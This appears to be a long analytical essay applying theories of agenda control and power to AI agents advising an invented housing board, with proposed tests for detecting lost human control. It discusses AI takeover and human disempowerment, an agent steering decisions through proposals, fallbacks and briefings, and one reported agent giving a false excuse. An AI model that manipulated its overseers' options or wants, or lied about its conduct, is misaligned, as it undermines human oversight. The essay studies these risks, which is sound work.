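The option that enters the voting last always wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore get any of the three results without casting a vote, hiding an option or misleading anybody.

This assumes that members vote for the option they like better each time. If they look ahead, the setter needs a different order but can still get any result. To get A, she puts A against C first and keeps B for last. The third member sees that C, her favourite, would then lose to B, which she likes least, so she votes for A, and A wins.

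*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies what happens when voters look ahead in larger problems. Earlier work had found that such voters limit an agenda setter who has to fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. In this paper, the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. In the paper's example, the setter ranks four options W, X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the existing policy is Z, her last choice. The first voter ranks them Z, W, X, Y; the second, X, Y, Z, W; and the third, Y, Z, W, X. There are three rounds, and the winner of the last round becomes policy.

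The setter proposes Y, then X, then W, and all three pass. In the first round, the voters can work out that accepting Y will lead to W and rejecting it will lead to X. Two of them prefer W to X, so they vote for Y. The committee ends up with W, although every member preferred Z, the policy it started with.

The paper proves that, with enough rounds, a setter of this kind always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other option, there is an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. This condition typically fails when the disagreement concerns one or two dimensions, such as how much to spend, but almost always holds with three or more, so a setter may gain by bundling unrelated questions. Deadlines also help her, and she is much weaker in models where members can reopen the matter forever.

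An AI agent that drafts each proposal after reading the minutes of the last vote would have the flexibility that makes this setter so strong. It would also need a consistent aim and a good idea of how the members would vote to have a comparable effect. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's vote on which aircraft to include in its fleet. It reports that control of the agenda appears to be enough, by itself, to control a group's decision in some circumstances, though nobody yet knew how wide a range of circumstances that was. A city could reduce the risk by letting members propose options themselves and reopen earlier votes.

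### Proposals that the voter can only take or leave

Agenda control can work through a single vote, even without a cycle of preferences. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses a body that makes one proposal, which the voters must accept or reject. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

Suppose a vote will decide how many millions to spend on repairs. If the proposal is rejected, the fallback is 0. The deciding voter would ideally spend 4, and the proposer 7. The voter likes an outcome less the further it is from 4. A proposal of 7 is three away and the fallback is four away, so she accepts 7. If she could have made the proposal, the result would have been 4.

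*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) states the general rule for a fallback of 0. The voter accepts anything up to twice her ideal (8 here). If she isn't sure of her ideal, she accepts anything up to twice what she expects it to be. A proposer who wants 7 therefore gets it without giving her any further information. Likewise, an AI agent that both makes the proposal and writes the briefing may reach its target with a briefing that contains little information.

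The fallback matters as much as the proposal. If it rises from 0 to 2, the voter will accept nothing above 6. With a fallback of 3 the limit is 5, and with a fallback of 4 the proposer can't move her at all. Romer and Rosenthal, whose proposer wants to spend as much as possible, suggested looking for this effect in Oregon's school budgets. Each district there could spend a certain sum without asking the voters, under a formula based on its 1916 spending. In their model, a lower fallback leads to a higher approved budget, as long as the fallback is below what the median voter wants. The model also implies that most voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without a vote, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

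For the housing board, the fallback is what happens to a family when the members reject the agent's recommendation. If rejection sends the file to the back of a six-month queue, a member may have good reason to approve a poor flat. Her approval is informed and free, but the agent has still had most of the influence over the decision. The agent can act as the proposer without wishes of its own, since a target such as closing files quickly would take the place of the 7. Letting the board amend a recommendation, or keep the file open for a week, would reduce the agent's advantage without changing the software.

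The board could also ask for several options instead of one. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2026), in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, explain why this may disappoint. In their example, a policy is worth x to the proposer and 2 − x to the person who must approve it, and x averages 1, so a policy picked at random is good for both. But the proposer sees all the available policies and chooses. If there are four, and he always picks the one he likes best, the x of his choice averages

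1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08

The approver then loses 0.08 on average, so if she can't judge the proposal herself, she should refuse it. With three policies the average is only 1.83, so she should accept.

With eight policies and a one-in-four chance that the approver can judge the proposal, the proposer offers something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time. Only 34 per cent of proposals pass, because the approver can't tell when he has done so. Offering a menu helps both of them if it includes a large share of the available policies, but a narrow menu can make approval even less likely than a single proposal would. Showing the housing board three options may therefore be little better than showing it one if the agent picked those three from forty.

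### Counting the groups that can decide

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to track the loss of human control with the mathematics of collective choice. They use the idea of a decisive coalition, a group whose members can settle a choice if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

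The three proposed measures are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. For example, a five-person city board that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each made up of three people. If the city gives votes to two AI systems, a majority becomes four out of seven, and there are 35 minimal coalitions. Thirty of these include at least one AI system, even though people still hold five of the seven votes.

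This is an example of what Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, one of their three routes by which human agency erodes. The other two are human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people who decide. In a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had excluded.

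Agenda control is also the hardest to detect by counting coalitions. If the agent has no vote but chooses which options the five members see, the board still has its ten all-human coalitions. To detect the agent's control, an analyst would have to treat the choice of options as a separate decision and count who is decisive in it, which at the housing board might be the agent alone.

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from such a state. The AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from every institution would be costly and complicated. But the formal description also fits some harmless arrangements. For example, if five people can act only unanimously, the single minimal coalition is all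 five of them. The distance to the end state is therefore informative only together with the measure of who belongs to the coalition.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking these measures over years, because each step in a gradual loss may look reasonable. They also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions and regular checks on whether an organisation could still take decisions back from its AI systems. Minimum participation would do little about agenda control, though, because requiring five people to vote doesn't ensure that important decisions reach them.

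### Whether AI adds a fourth face

Tumin and Edelmann (2025), in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, argue that the three faces no longer adequately describe power now that AI is involved. They say Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes all assumed that human institutions, working at human speed, created the setting in which people decide. AI systems now forecast what is likely to happen, rank the possibilities, prepare resources and defaults, and act when certain conditions are met. By the time a doctor or a regulator makes a visible choice, a system may already have ruled out many possible futures. They reserve the term "pre-emptive power" for systems that can act on their forecasts, alone or closely coordinated with people, and use "anticipatory influence" for systems that only shape information and expectations.

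Many of their examples are still cases of the second face, but faster and on a larger scale. A dashboard that puts some patients at the top, or a threshold that determines which cases reach an investigator, is a procedure that brings some issues up for decision and leaves others out. Bachrach and Baratz didn't require anyone to intend this, and they thought Springdale's leaders might be sustaining the town's biases unconsciously.

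Cases are harder when the system acts before there is anything to decide. Suppose the housing agent forecasts a cold winter and in January commits the year's repair money to boilers. In June the board wants to fix a leaking roof, but there is no money left. A complete and honest list of the board's options in June will not include the roof repair, because the agent has made it impossible without hiding anything. This is still control over which options come up for decision, and a human official can exercise it too by signing contracts early. But it leaves different evidence than hiding an option does, and an investigator who looks only at the moment of decision will miss it.

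The case for a fourth face is weak as a matter of classification, but the proposal is useful because it gives investigators a reason to start at the point where a system first acted on a forecast. In the January case, the boilers may have been the right choice, and the tenants may be glad of them, but the board has lost the chance to choose between boilers and the roof.

### Looking for the missing options

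A test for the second face follows from Bachrach and Baratz's argument, although they didn't write about AI. Someone independent of the agent should work out which options were available, and the board should then decide again with the missing ones included.

In the invented example, the city draws 50 files at random from the 1,000 that reached the board. A team of housing officers receives the tenants' original letters and the building records, without the agent's summaries, and lists every workable option it can find. The team and the board agree beforehand that "workable" means lawful, affordable and possible in time. The officers shouldn't use the same agent or another built on the same model, since either might overlook the same things.

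In 30 of the files, the team finds nothing the agent left out. The other 20 each lack at least one workable option. When the board sees the full lists for those 20, it chooses a missing option for 12 and keeps to the original options for the other eight.

The eight files are no cause for complaint, because much of an adviser's job is to leave out options the board wouldn't want, and a file with every conceivable option would be useless. The 12 are different because the omission changed the result. They make up 24 per cent of the sample, but with only 50 files sampled, the true share for the year could plausibly be from about 14 to 37 per cent, or 140 to 370 of the 1,000 files. The board overruled its agent on only 30 files all year, so its refusals may have affected far fewer families than the omissions did.

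The test can exaggerate the agent's control. Members may favor an option because it is new, or because they know their own officers found it. The city should mix the options without saying where each came from. It should also return some files with nothing added, to see how often members change their minds on a second look. If they do so on a fifth of the unchanged files, some of the 12 may also be second thoughts. The test is just as likely to understate the agent's control, because the officers can miss options too. They work in the same city and may share its habits, so an idea that nobody in the housing department has considered will probably be missing from both lists.

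In cases like the boilers, if the team lists what was workable on the day the board met, it will leave out whatever the agent had already made impossible. It should instead list what was workable when the agent first acted on the file.

Someone also has to find out why the 12 options were missing, by reading the files and the agent's instructions. The agent may have followed a rule that the board made and forgot, lacked the data, or learned from past refusals not to offer certain things. A longer list will not always help. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that people can have many options and still lack a meaningful choice, because a system has already defined what the decision is about. In Ji's account, the system can turn need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability before anyone sees the options. If the housing agent measures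 a family's need by what the family is likely to cost the city, every option may rest on that definition, and the officers could add ten more without changing it.

The sample of 50 also leaves out the 9,000 matters that the board never sees. The main question here is who made the delegation rules, including the rule that separates the 9,000 from the 1,000. If the agent sends up only cases it scores as difficult, its scoring sets the board's agenda. Tumin and Edelmann suggest asking who framed a system's objectives, who chose its data, who set its thresholds and who designed the means of overriding it. The city could put those questions to the board, then draw a random sample of the 9,000 and ask the members which ones they would have wanted to decide.

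The members who argued over the rules for months could probably answer, but those who inherited the rules and never read them through could not. For the first group, the 9,000 settlements largely carry out their own policy. Suppose instead that the agent had presented the rules as a single package to accept or reject. If the board's only alternative was to handle all 10,000 matters itself, it would have preferred almost any package. The board would have been in a much stronger position if it had the right to keep last year's rules or amend the new ones line by line.

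## The third face: who shapes what the deciders want

Suppose the invented housing board won every disagreement with its agent and saw every workable option. Neither counting conflicts nor restoring missing options would reveal a problem. But the members also read the agent's briefings on housing policy month after month, and they may have come to want the policies they present favourably. If so, the agent has done much to determine what the board wants, even though the board gets its way every time.

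The third face of power is power over what people want. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprints his 1974 essay almost unchanged and adds two chapters that defend some of its claims and withdraw others. The essay accepts most of Bachrach and Baratz's criticism of Dahl, but objects that they too looked for power only where somebody had a grievance. If an investigator found no grievance, open or hidden, they presumed that people agreed, and they suggested that perhaps only a philosopher could tell whether the agreement was genuine. Lukes thought they gave up too early. He argued that A can get B to do what B doesn't want to do, but can also shape what B wants, and that "the most effective and insidious use of power" is to prevent conflict from arising at all. People may put up with their position because they can't imagine another, think it natural, or believe that God ordained it, and so have no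 grievance.

One of the later chapters uses an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, although women had worse health and nutrition. A lack of complaints therefore seems to be poor evidence that people have what they need. But nothing in the survey shows that anyone lowered the widows' expectations, so it isn't yet evidence of power.

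### What the 1974 definition requires

In Lukes's 1974 essay, A exercises power over B by affecting B "in a manner contrary to B's interests". This definition depends on what counts as an interest. Dahl's side identified interests with the policies people openly supported. Bachrach and Baratz added grievances that never reached the agenda. Lukes argued that people's wants may come from a system that works against them. In that case, he held, their real interests are what they would want if they were able to choose.

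A conflict can therefore exist even when everyone agrees. In the essay's terms, a latent conflict is a contradiction between the interests of those who exercise power and the real interests of those they exclude. If the excluded became aware of their interests, which may never happen, the latent conflict would become an ordinary conflict of wants.

A tyrant could abuse this idea by claiming to know what his subjects really want. To prevent this, Lukes held that B, not A, must decide what B's real interests are. B must do so "under conditions of relative autonomy", which means above all independently of A's power, for example by taking part in democratic politics. Lukes later mentioned women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members soon stopped approving of traditions of deference.

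This definition, like Dahl's, implies that B would have thought or acted differently without A. In an open conflict, the investigator already has this counterfactual because B has said what B wants. Without open conflict, the investigator must justify the claim that B would have wanted something else and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it. Lukes admired Crenson's study of air pollution because it did both. It compared two similar, equally polluted steel towns, one of which acted against the smoke 13 years before the other. Lukes also suggested watching what people do when a regime relaxes its control, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, though he thought such evidence could never be conclusive.

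The definition fits an AI agent and a housing board awkwardly. An agent may have no interests of its own, so a latent conflict would have to involve whoever gains from the target it pursues. The board's members don't live in the flats, so one who comes to care more about speed than about tenants' choice may lose nothing personally, except perhaps some independence of judgement. Lukes considered the view that everyone has a real interest in autonomy, so that controlling people against their will can never be good for them. He found this view attractive but didn't adopt it. Under it, most influence would count as power.

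### What changed in 2005

By 2005 Lukes called his old definition of power a mistake. Power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use. He warns against confusing power with its exercise or with the resources behind it, since the United States had superior weapons in Vietnam and still could not achieve its aims. An agent that could change a board's mind would therefore have that power even in a year when all its briefings were balanced.

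Lukes now defines social power as the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's, for better or worse. Domination is one kind of social power. Those who dominate others constrain their choices and secure their compliance, and so prevent them from living as their "own nature and judgment dictate", a phrase he takes from Spinoza. Teachers, parents and conductors have power over others without necessarily dominating them. A law that makes people wear seat belts protects them, but he leaves open whether to call it beneficial power or justified domination.

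He also stopped treating each person's interests as a single thing. People have preferences, needs such as health and shelter that don't depend on those preferences, and long-term aims by which they judge their preferences, and these can conflict. Baldwin complains that the 1974 essay simply assumed the steelworkers in Crenson's polluted town could have clean air without losing jobs. The later answer is that their real interest was in having both, which would have required nationwide pollution controls. But if the city is short of flats, the housing board can't fully serve both its tenants' interest in moving soon and their interest in choosing where to live.

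Baldwin argues that even the new definition implies that power always benefits its holder, so it can't account for parents who bankrupt themselves to send their children to college. That reading seems too strict, because the definition also covers people who only affect the interests of others. But he repeats a more convincing point of Dahl's: if we define power and interests separately, we can still say everything we wanted to say about both. This is also the practical approach with AI, because a city can measure how far briefings change what members want before anyone has settled whether the change did harm.

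### How the faces affect one another

Censorship can end in sincere belief, as Lukes noted in his 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar. But shared symbols and rituals can also nurture resistance until people lose their fear and openly defy the powerful. Domination can also exist as a mere possibility, though it may stop working unless somebody occasionally uses coercion.

On the housing board, the third face of power can make the tests for the first two give reassuring results. If the agent's files leave out ground-floor flats for three years, new members may conclude that the city doesn't move disabled tenants. When independent officers put the option back, the members turn it down, so the test for missing options records the omission as harmless.

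Counting conflicts has the same weakness. Suppose a board disagreed with its agent on 120 files five years ago and now disagrees on only 32, winning 30 of them. Winning so often makes the board look very independent, but disagreements would fall whether the agent had learned the board's standards or the board had absorbed the agent's. The city could find out which happened by removing the names from first-year files and giving them to today's agent and today's members separately. If the agent's recommendations have moved towards the members' old views, the agent did most of the adapting. If the members' views have moved towards the agent's old recommendations, the city has reason to look at the briefings.

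A public meeting at which tenants address the board may be worth keeping even if it rarely changes a decision, because it lets someone other than the agent influence what the board members want.

### Four ways a briefing can change a mind

An AI agent could bring the members round to preferring speed in several ways, and the definitions don't treat them alike.

The AI might give the members true information, for instance that families wait 14 months on average and that many spend the time in hostels. It might persuade them by arguing openly that a year in a hostel is worse than a flat in the wrong district. It might manipulate them by putting a photograph of a squalid hostel room next to every request for more choice, because members who see the picture tend to refuse the request. Or it might shape what they want unintentionally. Suppose the city's database records dates but not whether tenants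 like their flats. Every briefing then has a chart of waiting times and nothing about satisfaction, and after a few years the members come to care about waiting times.

The table applies the definitions to these cases. Lukes reserves social power for human agents, so a reader who agrees with him would replace the AI agent with the city or the software company.

| How the briefing works | On the 1974 definition | On the 2005 definitions |
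|---|---|---|
| True information | Influence, unless the change goes against the members' interests | Power in the wide sense, but not domination |
| Persuasion by reasons | Both yes and no | Power in the wide sense, but not domination while members can weigh the reasons |
| Manipulation | Power, if it goes against their interests | Power, and domination if it works against their interests by impairing their judgement |
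| Shaping without an aim | Power, if it goes against their interests and someone could have known | Power if the effect was foreseeable, and domination on the same condition as manipulation |

Lukes saw no way to settle whether persuasion is a form of power. A persuader causes someone to think what they would not otherwise have thought, which looks like power. But the listener accepts the reasons independently, so the change seems to come from the reasons rather than the persuader. An investigator who measures only how far minds have changed will not distinguish good arguments from other kinds of influence.

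True information can also mislead if somebody selects it badly. In 2005 Lukes redescribed the Marxist notion of false consciousness as the result of a "power to mislead", which ranges from censorship to encouraging people's errors in reasoning. An agent that reported only the longest waits would mislead the board even if every sentence in its briefings were true.

"Nudging", which steers people's choices without removing options or changing their incentives much, is close to manipulation. The preface in Circus Bazaar describes the dispute over whether nudging helps people act in their own interests or exploits their biases without their knowledge, and doesn't settle it. But it cites research that found that teaching people simple skills, such as understanding risks and probabilities, can work better than nudging them. A city could apply this by teaching its board members to read a chart of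 waiting times and to notice when the chart that should be beside it is missing.

The hardest case is when someone shapes what others want without aiming to. Neither definition of power requires intention, but Lukes requires that whoever exercised the power could have found out the consequences. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine exercises power over its customers even if its scientists didn't know of the danger, because they could have checked. Cigarette makers did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. Lukes ties power to responsibility because he thinks we locate power in order to establish who is answerable for the results. He also quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who observed that we come to like the foods we ate as children, and that the word "domination" would stop being useful if it covered that.

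So the missing chart may not be anyone's exercise of power at first, but it may become one once the city has measured how its briefings affect the members. The effect is then foreseeable, so an official who leaves the briefings unchanged can no longer plead ignorance.

### The split-briefing test

Lukes's demand for a counterfactual suggests a test for AI. The city, or a group of cities, should compare deciders who read AI briefings with similar deciders who get their briefings elsewhere, and follow both over time.

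In the invented example, 40 similar housing boards take part. A lottery assigns 20 to receive briefings from the AI agent and 20 to receive them from human housing officers. The lottery should assign whole boards, because members of the same board would tell each other what they had read. At the start and again after a year, someone outside the housing department asks every member whether the city should put speed before tenant choice. It would help to ask about concrete cases too, such as a family that can have one flat today or choose from three in two months.

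| Share of members who put speed first | At the start | After a year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards with AI briefings | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Boards with officers' briefings | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

The five-point rise in the second group might come from a news story about homelessness, or from what the officers wrote. The AI boards would probably have seen the same news, so the AI briefings added an estimated 30 − 5 = 25 points. Because both groups started at 40 per cent, this equals the difference between the final figures, 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25. This is Dahl's M again, except that the response is a want instead of a vote, and the comparison is between two kinds of briefing instead of between acting and not acting.

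Forty boards is a small sample. If each has five members and all 200 answered independently, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 38 points. But colleagues influence each other, so the real range is wider. In the extreme case where members of the same board always agree, each side has only 20 independent opinions, and a gap of 25 points could be due to chance.

The comparison group needs as much thought as the AI group. No briefing is neutral, and housing officers have views about speed and choice too. Lukes describes two people who each do enough to change someone's behaviour. He counts both as exercising power, even though neither makes a difference to the result, because the other would have produced it alone. Similarly, if the officers were as keen on speed as the agent, both groups might reach 70 per cent and the test would show no difference. The test could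 also show no difference if the officers quietly used the same AI system to draft their briefings.

To help show how the AI briefings work, another 20 boards could receive the same facts as the AI group in a plain table, without the agent's arguments, pictures or emphasis. If 65 per cent of their members came to put speed first, most of the shift would be a response to the facts, and the city should check whether the agent chose them fairly. If only 45 per cent did, the facts alone would have changed hardly anyone's priorities, and someone should read the agent's prose closely.

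The test should run for more than a year if possible, since a small monthly effect may add up. The city could then stop the AI briefings for six months to see, on a modest scale, what people do when power relaxes. If support for speed fell back towards 45 per cent, the members' preference had depended on a steady supply of briefings. If it stayed at 70 per cent, they might have formed a settled conviction or just kept a habit, and the city couldn't tell which from the figure alone.

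A trial of ordinary briefings also measures only what the agent did, but power is a capacity. The agent might be able to shift the members' preferences much further if somebody instructed it to try. The city would have to test that separately, preferably on volunteers who know they will be reading one-sided material.

### Why 25 points do not show domination

With enough boards and a fair lottery, a difference of 25 points would be good evidence that the AI briefings changed what members wanted, but not that the change was bad for anybody. Perhaps the members had never understood what 14 months in a hostel does to a child, and the officers had never told them. The agent's influence would then be large and welcome, and the boards briefed by officers would be deciding without important information.

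To call the change domination, the city would need evidence beyond the percentages. It would have to show that the briefings impaired the members' judgement, for instance by hiding the drawbacks of speed, and that the result worked against someone's interests. It should consider the members' interests and the tenants' interests separately. If tenants began refusing more flats, or asking for transfers within months of moving in, that would suggest they had lost something. The city would still have to weigh that loss against the shorter waits, and tenants might disagree about which mattered more.

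The members' side is harder, because the officers' boards show what members want after reading the officers' briefings, not what free members would want. To get closer to relative autonomy, the city could bring all 200 members together after the trial and show them both sets of briefings and the results. It could let them question tenants and argue with each other without the agent or the officers in the room, then ask them again what they want. Critics doubt that anyone can say when people are autonomous enough for their answers to reveal their real interests, and members can't unlearn a year of reading in a weekend. But the members' answers would still be informative. If support among the AI group dropped from 70 per cent to 50, many members would have disowned a preference once they saw where it came from. If support in the other group rose to 70 per cent when its members saw the agent's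 figures, the more likely explanation would be that the officers had been leaving something out.

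## The view that only humans can hold power

Dahl and Lukes both reserved power for human beings. On their view, an AI agent whose briefings change what a housing board wants does not have power over the board, though it seems natural to say that it does. If they were right, a board that has lost control has lost it to other people, such as the company that developed the agent, its owner, or the officials who operate it.

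Dahl limited his definition of power to people partly for convenience. In 1957 he noted that we also speak of power over animals and objects, but he thought political scientists would have their "hands full" with human beings. His actors could be offices, governments and nation-states as well as individuals. His measure M doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so calculating it doesn't require the powerful party to be a person.

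In his preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes declines to predict what AI will do to power, beyond observing that it empowers people with the expertise to use it over people without. But he holds on principle that we attribute social power to individual or collective agents, and not to structures, forces, "machines or algorithms". We hold the powerful responsible and assume that their power advances their interests, and neither seems to make sense for software. Lukes accepts that in its thinnest meaning power is just the capacity to produce effects, as in horse power, so he could agree that the AI agent affects the board and still deny that it has power over the members.

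Another argument for this view is practical. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that the results of AI systems come mainly from design decisions, including errors and random factors, and that manufacturers and operators step in when a system doesn't serve their purposes. If so, talk of AI agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities responsible. Officials have a motive to talk this way, because it lets them blame a decision such as an eviction on "the algorithm".

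People can also pose as AI agents. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Within days, the technology press went from announcing that human-level AI had arrived to reporting that people could operate the accounts. Tens of thousands of real agents were also active there, so neither explanation was right for every post.

### Large models as a cultural technology

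Lukes takes much of his case from *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have produced, usually in a simplified form. A buyer can act on a price without knowing how the factory works. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers during training. Chatbots seem like agents because people have always found it easier to take in information through characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit.

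On this view, large models can still matter a great deal. Farrell and Shalizi return to the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where one of their examples is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the grain. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked technical.

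The elevator owners had power over the farmers. It would be odd to say that the grades did, even though they greatly affected who got what. If the housing agent is like a grading scheme, an investigator should look for the people who gain from how it sorts tenants. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an agent writes letters, schedules repairs and chooses its next step, while a grade does nothing by itself.

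### What AI agents do in late 2026

Lukes goes further than his source, Farrell and colleagues, by presenting their argument as a claim that the very idea of creating autonomous, intelligent agents is misconceived. They object to treating large models as such agents, but see no reason in principle why an artificial system could never have the relevant abilities. In March 2025, they distinguished large models from "more agentive systems". Developers now routinely build agents out of large models by letting a model act, receive the result and act again.

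Lukes says that large models lack, among other things, the ability to revise their picture of the world in light of evidence. Agents in late 2026 do this within a task. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message and tries something else. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes agents as updating their plans in response to new information. The underlying model usually changes much less often, because retraining a large model is expensive.

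Lukes also says that large models have no conception of truth and falsity. The evidence on this is mixed. A coding agent can tell a working program from a broken one, whether or not it has a concept of truth. But in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded the belongings of the company's employees, one agent excused a late reply by claiming it had been busy since moving into a new place.

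Nor is everything that AI systems produce a summary of what people have written. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) sets the cultural technology view beside "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, and the move came from training in which the program played against itself. (AlphaGo isn't a language model, so this counts against a general claim about machines more than against Farrell and colleagues.)

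Whether agents form new goals is harder to judge. One employee in Project Deal told her agent to buy itself a present for under five dollars, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls. Nobody had suggested ping-pong balls, but she had given it the goal of buying a present. Agents regularly set themselves intermediate goals, sometimes ones their developers don't want. One could object that these goals come from training, but people's goals come from their upbringing in a similar way.

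Lukes adds that AI models lack independent moral judgement, the ability to tell what is moral from what is merely customary. Even if he is right, this has little to do with power, since a gangster without any moral judgement can still control a street.

### How much agency power requires

The philosopher Seth Lazar agrees with Lukes that agents, not social structures, hold power, but he requires less for agency. In *Automatic Authorities* he argues that a system could exercise power without being conscious or a moral agent. Roughly, A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and isn't under the effective control of some other agent. A program that applies fixed rules is probably a tool of the people who installed it. But a system may hold power itself if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it works too fast and on too large a scale for its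 makers to control. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clearly exercise power over their users.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* denies that AI systems could do otherwise, because they behave deterministically. However, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle and found that answers varied considerably when they gave the same model the same prompt 100 times. Since dice also vary, it seems more relevant that the agent would have recommended something else if the tenant's letter had given different reasons. But a thermostat also responds to its circumstances, so Lazar's account depends mostly on effective control.

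*The Digital Gorilla* counts something as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass it. This test avoids the question of what AI systems are like inside. The paper compares it to the way courts and governments came to treat companies as actors without supposing that a company has a mind. An AI system qualifies because, unlike a market, it has a clear boundary and issues decisions that can be traced back to it.

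This criterion seems too generous. Drivers plan around a traffic light, treat red as an order and can't easily get past it, but the power belongs to the authority that sets the timings. One of the paper's examples raises the same doubt. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled during the pandemic. After a public outcry it dropped the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. The paper treats this reversal as evidence that AI systems have only borrowed legitimacy, which can collapse after one failure, but it is also evidence that ministers had kept effective control and hadn't been using it.

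The view depends on what power requires besides systematic effects on what other people do. If power requires aims of one's own, then an agent pursuing a target that the city chose has no power. But a bailiff also carries out other people's purposes, and tenants have good reason to think he has some power over them.

Suppose instead that power requires responsibility. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) gives a good reason to keep responsibility with humans, because nobody can hold an AI system to account and any blame assigned to it is lost in what the paper calls an "ethics sink". It also denies that AI systems are mere tools, and compares them to muscles and ligaments that connect an institution's intentions to its actions. Even if all of this is true, there may be no responsible person who determined a particular result. If nobody could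 have foreseen the result, then on this account nobody had power over it, and the board still did not determine it.

If systematic effects are enough for power, the agent has power over the board whenever its advice changes votes. But a cold winter also changes votes on heating repairs, so this standard is too broad for deciding who should be accountable for a decision.

An investigator can detect hollow authority without settling whether only humans can hold power, because the board has lost control if a company, an official or a piece of software determines the outcomes instead. The dispute matters for the next step, finding out where control went, which is partly a question of fact.

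### When AI power takes power from people

Even if an AI system has power, people may not have lost any. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates power over others from the power to achieve things. A common argument holds that AI systems will seek power because money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Bales points out that this argument concerns the power to achieve things, which one party can gain without another losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. But illegitimate power over others, which he calls domination, always disempowers somebody.

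So an argument that AI power leads to human disempowerment needs another step. An AI system might take resources that people need, or use its abilities to control them or change the world around them. Whether it would do so depends largely on the scope of its goals. A system that has to advise on one share purchase in the next minute has little reason to take over anything, but one that pursues as much money as possible might. Bales finds the existing arguments for the most radical outcomes speculative.

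He also distinguishes domination from two other losses. People are incapacitated if they lose the ability to build good lives, and humanity is disenfranchised if it loses its influence over the course of civilisation. In one of his scenarios, people live well on Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the galaxy without consulting them.

Similarly, suppose the agent in the invented city discovers 50 empty flats that nobody knew about. The board can now house 50 more families, so the agent's ability has added to the board's. If the agent also allocates the flats before the board meets, the families are just as well housed, but the board has had no say in which families were chosen.

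### A test of where control went

None of these works proposes a test for whether control has gone to the people behind an AI system or to something in the system that nobody controls. Lazar's condition of effective control suggests one, though. The city should first vary the instructions while keeping the model fixed, then vary the model while keeping the instructions fixed, and see which change affects the outcomes.

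In the invented example, the city takes 200 closed files and removes the names. It tells the agent to favour either speed or tenants' choice, and runs it on either its present model or one from another developer. Each of the four combinations handles every file ten times, because answers vary by chance, which makes 8,000 recommendations. The city counts how often the agent recommends the first available flat over waiting for a better match. The table shows two possible results.

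| Model and instructions | If instructions matter most | If the model matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Present model, favour speed | 80% | 78% |
| Present model, favour choice | 30% | 74% |
| Other model, favour speed | 75% | 41% |
| Other model, favour choice | 25% | 37% |

In the middle column, changing the instructions moves the result by 50 points and changing the model moves it by five, so whoever writes the instructions largely determines what the agent recommends. In the right-hand column, the instructions move the result by only four points and the model by 37, so an official who rewrites the instructions will change very little. The city should also show board members some of the recommendations, since a change in the advice matters only if it changes what the board decides.

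Researchers already run experiments of this kind. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) had several models divide a sum of money with another player. It kept the request the same and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The prompts ranged from blank to realistic ones based on those of commercial chatbots. Anthropic's Project Vend, in which an AI agent ran a small shop, is less useful for this purpose because its second phase changed both the model and the instructions, so either could have caused any difference in the shop's results.

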